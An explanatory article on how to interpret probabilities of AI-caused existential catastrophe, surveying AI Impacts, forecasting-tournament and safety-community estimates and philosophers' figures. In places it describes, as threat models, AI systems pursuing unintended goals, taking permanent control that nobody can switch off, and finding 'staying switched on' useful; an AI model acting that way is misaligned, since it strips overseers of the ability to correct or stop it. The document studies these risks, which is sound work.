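# Expert estimates of existential risk from AI, and what order-of-magnitude probabilities can tell us

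## What does a stated probability of existential catastrophe mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another outcome from which humanity can never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humankind could end. In this scenario, people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and mistakenly give it the wrong goal, which it pursues at their expense. Later writers added other routes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the routes into misuse (a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately, for example by designing a pathogen), misalignment (a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend) and systemic risk (people gradually lose control of institutions without any single system misbehaving).

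AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no record to consult, and much of the debate relies on estimates. AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers have stated probabilities, often informally called p(doom), and most of their figures are round, such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Some authors claim accuracy only to the nearest power of ten. The meaning of such a figure depends on which event it refers to and what kind of probability it is.

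### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he reworded the definition to specify premature extinction and the potential for desirable development. Permanence matters more to this concept than the death toll. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and one of their historical examples is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population.

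Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe and easier to recognise. In permanent disempowerment, humanity survives but irreversibly loses control over its future, for instance to AI systems that nobody can switch off or overrule. Most writers count this as an existential catastrophe, though someone who thinks people could flourish indefinitely under benign machine rule might exclude some cases. Grey and Segerie also include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, whose rulers could be human.

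Suppose a researcher assigns a 4% probability to extinction, 5% to disempowerment with survivors and 1% to a permanent human tyranny. She can truthfully answer "4%", "9%" or "10%" to questions that a newspaper reader would think are the same.

The broad event also involves a value judgement. Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on, but humanity never develops into something greater), "shrieks" (it does develop, but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a later civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth having). Someone who sees no loss in humanity staying as it is will not count a crunch as a disaster, so she may give a lower probability of existential catastrophe than Bostrom would while predicting the same future. Writers also use the term differently. *Problems with Defining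 an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that they more often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out how a large disaster and an existential one fit together. Write C for a specified AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and E for an existential outcome. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

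To use invented figures, if the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and humanity would then have a 25% chance of never recovering, the chance of both is 5%. Multiplying the two figures doesn't require them to be independent, because the second is conditional on the first. Gradual loss of control without a catastrophe might add 3%, for a total of 8%. Someone thinking only of a sudden disaster will leave out that 3%.

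### Credence in something that can happen only once

A weather service can check its forecasts of a 10% chance of rain against thousands of earlier days. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases of some kind in which the event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes where this definition fails. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and many events cannot be repeated.

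The frequency also depends on the class of cases one counts, and for AI this choice determines the result almost entirely. About 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, by an estimate that Bostrom repeats, while 0% of the technologies humans have invented have caused human extinction. Neither proportion is *the* probability that AI will cause human extinction.

A stated probability of existential catastrophe is therefore nearly always a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bostrom explicitly defines "probability" as the best current subjective estimate. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test. Beforehand, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding had to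 act on what they knew. A credence of 10% can therefore be reasonable even if the event was never going to happen.

The classic way to measure a credence is through betting. Your degree of belief in an event is 10% if 10 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. Betting also shows why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives 4% to extinction and 5% to disempowerment with survivors, but only 8% to "one or the other". A bettor can buy the combined ticket from him for 8 pence and sell him the two separate tickets for a total of 9. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps a penny. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

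"Only a fool would bet on human extinction", Bostrom wrote, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explains that the price of a betting ticket may measure the probability that the event occurs *and* that somebody pays the prize. For extinction, that joint probability is zero, however likely the bettor thinks extinction is.

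One way to fix the betting definition is to ask what price a person would consider fair for the bet, whether or not she would take it. Another is to compare the event with a random draw. A 10% credence in extinction then means being as confident that extinction will happen as that a ball drawn at random from a bag of one red and nine white balls will be red.

### Odds, powers of ten and averages

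Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even", which is odds between 1 to 2 and 1 to 1.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% and 10% are one order of magnitude apart, and 0.1% and 10% are two. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%, even though the first covers 0.9 percentage points and the second covers 9. The midpoint between 1% and 10% on this scale is about 3%, while their ordinary average is 5.5%.

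| Probability | Odds | Logarithm of the probability (base 10) | Logarithm of the odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | −0.004 | 2.00 |

The two logarithms are nearly equal for small probabilities but diverge for large ones, as in the lower rows of the table. Probabilities of doom of 90% and 99% have the same order of magnitude, but the chance of escaping doom is ten times smaller at 99%, and the odds reflect that difference.

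The two usual summaries of a group of estimates, the median and the mean, can differ widely. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is 20%, mostly because of the 82% answer.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Credences are personal, but some are still better than others. One way to judge them is by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten occur, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single 10% estimate cannot be well or badly calibrated.

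Calibration is also only one part of accuracy. Suppose that five of ten events occur. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will occur. Another forecaster gives 90% to each of the five that occur and 10% to each of the others. She is slightly miscalibrated, since all of her 90% events occurred, but her forecasts are clearly better. The encyclopedia's notes credit the general point to the philosopher James Joyce.

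A scoring rule avoids this problem by grading each forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. With natural logarithms, if the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 2.3 and a forecast of 1% scores 4.6.

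Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, but the penalty for misreporting can be slight. If she believes 10% and reports 10%, her expected Brier score is 0.090. If she instead understates her belief tenfold and reports 1%, her expected score worsens only to 0.098.

### Four things to settle before comparing two numbers

Grey and Segerie collect p(doom) figures from a dozen well-known people, ranging from 0% to 99.9%, and warn that many of them give no timeframe and that they mean different things by "doom". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise requires anyone who states such a probability to define the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions. Four questions matter most when comparing one person's figure with another's.

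1. **What is the event?** TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quotes two figures from a single podcast with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano: a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. The headline carried the 50%. The cause belongs to the event as well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version updated to March 2026, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% from all causes together, of which AI contributes about 3 percentage points.

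2. **By when?** A steady risk of 10% per decade compounds to about 65% over a century, while 10% spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. Deadlines also slip in retelling, as when the summary at the head of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) turned a researcher's "within the next decade" into "this decade".

3. **Under what conditions?** Some figures hold only if somebody builds advanced AI, others only if nobody intervenes to make it safe. Someone who expects a 40% chance of catastrophe without any preventive effort, and thinks such efforts have a three-in-four chance of averting it, has an all-things-considered figure of 10%.

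4. **Whose view is it?** People often adopt the probability of someone they regard as an expert, as they do with a weather forecaster. A researcher whose own reading of the arguments suggests 30% may say 10% after learning that forecasters she respects say 2%. Both answers are honest. But whoever averages her 10% with the forecasters' 2% counts the forecasters twice.

Stated probabilities can mislead when people are estimating different things. Suppose Ines and Omar both believe there is an even chance that somebody builds AI more capable than humans by 2100, a 10% chance of existential catastrophe by that date if somebody does, and no chance of one from AI otherwise. Ines says "10%", assuming the technology exists, while Omar multiplies by the chance that it will exist and says "5%". Petra also says "10%", but she means the unconditional probability of human extinction from AI by 2040. She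 disagrees with both of them, even though her number matches Ines's. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and 2040 comes before 2100, so her estimate implies at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which Ines and Omar put at 5%.

### Rounded numbers and coarse beliefs

Even after all four questions are answered, "10%" can describe two different states of mind. One person has estimated 11.5% and rounds it for ease of speech, and a follow-up question would bring out the finer value. Another person has no finer value and says "10%" because he is confident that 0.1% is too low and 90% too high, and 10% is the nearest round number. If pressed to choose between 7% and 15%, he would be making something up. If he is confident in the nearest power of ten, or in a range of about a factor of three either way (roughly 3% to 30%), he holds an order-of-magnitude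 credence, one form of what philosophers call an imprecise credence.

The two people would bet differently. The person who rounded would buy or sell a £1 ticket at a single fair price near 11.5 pence. The other might buy at 3 pence, sell at 30, and do neither at prices in between.

Survey researchers have used follow-up questions to distinguish people who round a precise probability from those who have only an imprecise one. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) asked older Americans without dementia how likely they were to develop it, then let those who had rounded or approximated replace their answer with an exact figure or a range. Nearly half of the respondents held imprecise probabilities, and almost a third of those with a precise probability had rounded it. First answers also tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones,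 compared with the same people's answers after the follow-up. These proportions may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because dementia is a familiar condition with known rates. But when so many people lack a precise probability for a common illness, it would be surprising if most had one for existential catastrophe.

The answer scale can also make estimates coarser. A respondent might put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 0.4%, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row. If she can answer only in whole percentages, she has to choose between 0%, the answer she would give for a logical contradiction, and 1%, which is two and a half times her estimate.

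## What have surveys of AI researchers and forecasters found?

Surveys of experts on the future of AI go back to at least 2009, and in a survey in 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how likely a very bad outcome was. Most of the figures in today's debate come from a handful of later surveys. In these, the typical AI researcher puts the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%. The typical superforecaster, someone with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, puts the probability of extinction well under 1%. People who work on reducing the risk often give estimates of 20% or more.

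### Researchers who publish on AI

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the team wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded. In October 2023 it added four publication venues and received 2,778 responses. In the 2023 round, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider pool probably doesn't account for differences between the two years.

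Everyone who completed the survey saw two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked respondents to suppose that somebody eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked about extinction directly, in one of three versions assigned at random.

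The most widely distributed version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. It set no deadline and did not ask respondents to assume that anyone builds a particular kind of AI. This outcome is close to existential catastrophe, but it probably excludes a permanent tyranny run by humans. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed these answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

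Another version, with 661 answers, asked only about catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. A third, with 655 answers, asked about the next hundred years. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% was 47% for the general version, 51% for the version about control and 41% for the version with a deadline. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. The version about control has the highest median although it describes a narrower event than the general one, which is a first sign of how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

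In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, giving "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 58% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least 10%. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

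The median for this question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers did not become more pessimistic about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, even though the date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

Grace and colleagues also compare their results with those of other teams. A 2019 survey of researchers from NeurIPS and ICML used the same five outcomes and found a median of 2% for "extremely bad"; 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. In a 2022 survey of researchers who publish on computational linguistics, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This last result is hard to compare with the others, because someone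 who gives such a catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 40% could both call it plausible.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures below come from press coverage, not AI Impacts' own report, and the most detailed account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people responded. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those it had invited by mistake.

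The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and the mean was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives a median of 10%, with a mean of 18%.

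A small change in opinion could have doubled the median between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question already gave 10% or more, so the median would have doubled if another 3 in every 100 had moved from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question combined, the share giving 10% or more rose from roughly 47% in 2023 (calculated from the published shares) to 51% in 2024. The mean for the general question rose by about two percentage points. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so some of these modest increases could reflect a change in who answered.

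The survey team does not claim that its respondents represent the whole AI industry. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to choose whom to invite. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

Researchers who give a high probability of catastrophe do not necessarily want AI development to slow down. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion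 may have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions and respondents also differed.

Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which 83% of the AI Impacts respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

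### Who answers, and who doesn't

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 15% took the survey in 2023 and 17% in 2022. Without assumptions about the 85% who didn't respond in 2023, the results establish very little about the whole group. If 47% of respondents give a probability of at least 10%, but none of the nonrespondents would have, the share among all the researchers contacted is only about 7%. If all of the nonrespondents would have, it is 92%. The true share depends on how similar the people who answered are to the people who didn't.

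When Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on an online forum, a reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey. The reader thought these researchers would probably have answered differently from those who responded.

Even a moderate difference in response rates can affect the median. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If researchers who hold this view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who don't, only about half of all the researchers contacted would hold it, and the median for the whole group would be on the verge of falling below 5%. If they were twice as likely, the share would be about 41% and the median would be below 5%.

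AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives reasons to think that no such imbalance occurred. The team wrote individually to every author it could reach and paid people to take part. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts admits that some people may have recognised its name or remembered an earlier survey.

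About 95% of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had all been the least concerned. The 2022 results are weaker evidence because only 536 of the 738 respondents finished, and just 149 answered the general question about extinction.

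An influx of committed safety researchers is very unlikely to have produced the survey's 5% median probability of extinction or disempowerment. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% of respondents described the topic as a particular interest of theirs.

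This comparison is less helpful against the opposite worry, that researchers who find the subject silly refused to take part. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up something like 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. At 10%, they would be about 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would stay at 5%.

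AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only around one in ten of the researchers contacted, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the estimates.

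The evidence makes it hard to dismiss the 5% median as the opinion of a self-selected group of worriers, but it doesn't establish the median to within a percentage point or two. The median among all the researchers contacted could plausibly be 3%, but 0.1% would be surprising.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It published the results in 2023. Participants forecast alone, then in teams with members of their own group, and then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. They explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another over several months. One of the questions was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Unlike AI Impacts' question, it did not cover permanent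 disempowerment.

Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, 3% among specialists in AI, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. Compared with the superforecasters' median, the general existential-risk experts' was about twelve times as high and the AI specialists' about eight times as high.

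These groups are small, so their medians are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the median is 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI specialists, which overlap slightly. The intervals for the other expert groups lie entirely above the superforecasters', including that for general existential-risk experts, which is 1.9% to 14%. This is good evidence that superforecasters are more optimistic than experts, but the estimates are too imprecise to support an exact ratio of eight or twelve.

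Individuals disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates from the superforecasters and experts together ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th.

Months of argument did not close the gap between superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters heard the case for AI risk from specialists, and the experts heard from competent sceptics, so ignorance of the other side's arguments can't be the whole explanation. Participants may have weighed the same arguments differently, or may have had little reason to revise a forecast that nobody will be able to grade before 2100.

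### Catastrophes short of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks for specific, measurable predictions and later checks their accuracy. In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

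Each figure assumes a particular pace of progress. Someone who accepted both and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall probability at 6%.

Neither is an estimate of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would leave more than seven billion alive. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a much larger share of its people. Since extinction would also kill more than 10% of humanity, a person's probability of extinction can't be higher than their answer to this question, but it can be far lower. If a forecaster gives the mass-death event a 10% probability and thinks one in ten such disasters would end in extinction, her probability of extinction from AI is 1%.

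The panel's question also leaves out the outcome in which AI systems take permanent control without killing many people. If the same forecaster gives that outcome a 6% probability, her probability of existential catastrophe is at least 7%. A forecaster's answer about mass death can therefore be higher or lower than her probability of existential catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". It reports the views of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only 4% at frontier AI companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning.

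*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, reports that experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, five categories remained above 10%, including power centralisation and a category that covers weapons and cyberattacks.

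One million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe. An expert can therefore give a 10% chance to such a catastrophe by 2030 and a one in ten thousand chance to extinction without contradiction. The 18 probabilities can't be added up, because a single event could fall into several categories.

IDM compares the study with the 2022 tournament, which it says put the chance of human extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That was the AI specialists' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that.

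### People who work on AI safety

The highest medians come from people whose job is to reduce the risk. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend a summit for leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. This was a highly selected group, since it included only people who had chosen a career in or near the field, received a place at the summit, answered the survey and consented to publication.

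Earlier surveys of the same community gave similar results. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research. A drastic loss of value doesn't require anyone to die, so these estimates aren't probabilities of extinction.

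Also in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They asked respondents to assume that one had already happened because of AI and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause, so the answers don't measure the overall risk. Respondents reported low confidence in their answers, which is a reason to be cautious when people from the same field state a p(doom) to the nearest percentage point.

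Selection effects are strongest in interviews. SMARTmania describes a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are useful evidence of what these individuals believe, but not of what a typical employee thinks.

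### The headline figures side by side

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2022 | 559 of 738 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
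| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, December 2024 | A subset of 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 15 general existential-risk experts | Extinction | 2100 | Median 4.75% |
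| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May to June 2026 | Experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Bensinger's survey, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI does not do what its deployers intended | None | Median 30% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
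| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### How much depends on who is asked?

The median probabilities for extinction, disempowerment or a drastic loss of value range from 0.38% to 30%, a factor of about 80. They differ partly because these are different events. Only comparisons between groups that answered the same question can show how much the estimates depend on who was asked.

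In the tournament, which fixed the event and deadline, the general existential-risk experts' median was about twelve times the superforecasters', or slightly more than one order of magnitude. The AI Impacts surveys and the 2026 summit survey also asked about nearly the same event. The summit's median of 25% is two and a half times the researchers' 10% from December 2024, and five times their 5% from 2023. Only the summit question had a deadline, which was 2100. A deadline can lower a consistent person's answer but not raise it, so the real difference between the groups may be larger.

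The median can therefore vary by a factor of between two and twelve depending on the group surveyed. Answers often vary even more within a group. All respondents to the 2023 survey had published at leading AI venues, and many read the same question, yet one in twenty answered 0% and another one in twenty answered 70% or more.

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. These estimates don't independently support the researchers' figure, and counting them alongside the surveys would partly count the surveys twice. Of the explanations that accompanied the estimates, 18% referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the estimates plausibly reflect an average of what humans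 have written, shaped by how developers trained the models.

The consistent differences between groups may partly reflect how much people know or have thought about AI risk. In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on. Similarly, in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

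One explanation is that studying the arguments makes people more worried. Another is that people who are already worried study the arguments, while those who find the idea far-fetched never learn the vocabulary. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey taken at a single moment. The tournament comes closer to a test because superforecasters were exposed to the experts' case for several months. Their median stayed far below the experts', which counts against the view that anyone who hears the arguments will come to share the experts' estimates.

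## What probabilities have philosophers given, and on what grounds?

Philosophers were estimating the probability of human extinction before most of these surveys took place. Three of the best-known estimates come from John Leslie in 1996, Nick Bostrom in 2002 and Toby Ord in 2020. Leslie and Bostrom estimated the risk from all causes together. Ord also separately estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, while one of his critics estimated 0.05%.

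All of these figures are personal credences. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources that estimate the chance of various global disasters. In 45% of them, including every source that discussed AI, the estimate rested at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. The reasons behind each figure therefore matter more than the figure itself, and they differ a good deal between philosophers.

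### Leslie and the doomsday argument

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explains that he was first inclined to put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 5%, given dangers such as nuclear war, global warming and runaway nanotechnology. He raised this to 40% after considering the same dangers in light of the doomsday argument, which treats when you happen to be alive as evidence about how long humanity will last.

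Leslie gives rough numbers in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*. If humans spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one in 100,000 of all the people who ever live will have lived as early as you. If humans die out soon, about 10% will have been your contemporaries, because the population has grown so quickly. Your place in history would be very unusual in the first case and fairly ordinary in the second. According to the argument, this should make you more confident that extinction is near.

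Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in response to evidence, determines the size of the change:

odds of early extinction afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of living now if extinction comes early ÷ chance of living now if it doesn't)

A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so raising the first to the second takes a ratio in brackets of about 13. Leslie's galactic example implies a ratio of at least 10,000, which would raise a 5% credence above 99%. He therefore can't have reached 40% by applying the argument mechanically to that example. His figure must also depend on other judgements, such as how numerous the surviving humans would be and how far he trusted the argument.

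Others have used versions of the doomsday argument to reach very different conclusions. Beard and colleagues found one author who gave humanity less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years and another who gave it a 20% chance of dying out within a century. The results depend on which version an author uses, how long or populous human history might be, and whether the risk is steady or comes in peaks. Bostrom, who has worked extensively on such reasoning, thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that it is a mistake to apply it to our situation, because some of its required conditions do not hold.

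The London Review of Books, in *The End of the World*, describes the argument as a priori, meaning that it doesn't rest on observations of the dangers themselves. So even if it works, it gives no reason to fear one danger, such as AI, more than another, such as a pandemic.

Leslie also gave a lower figure in his book *The End of the World*, published in the same year as the article. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book, quotes him as putting the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30% chance of extinction. The reviewer adds that Leslie chose not to combine the separate probabilities of the dangers he discussed. The 30% is an overall impression after a long survey of the evidence.

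### Bostrom and the Oxford conference

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. His figure has no deadline, covers all causes, and includes existential catastrophes that leave people alive. He gave no separate number for AI, but he did rank possible causes of sudden extinction by rough probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

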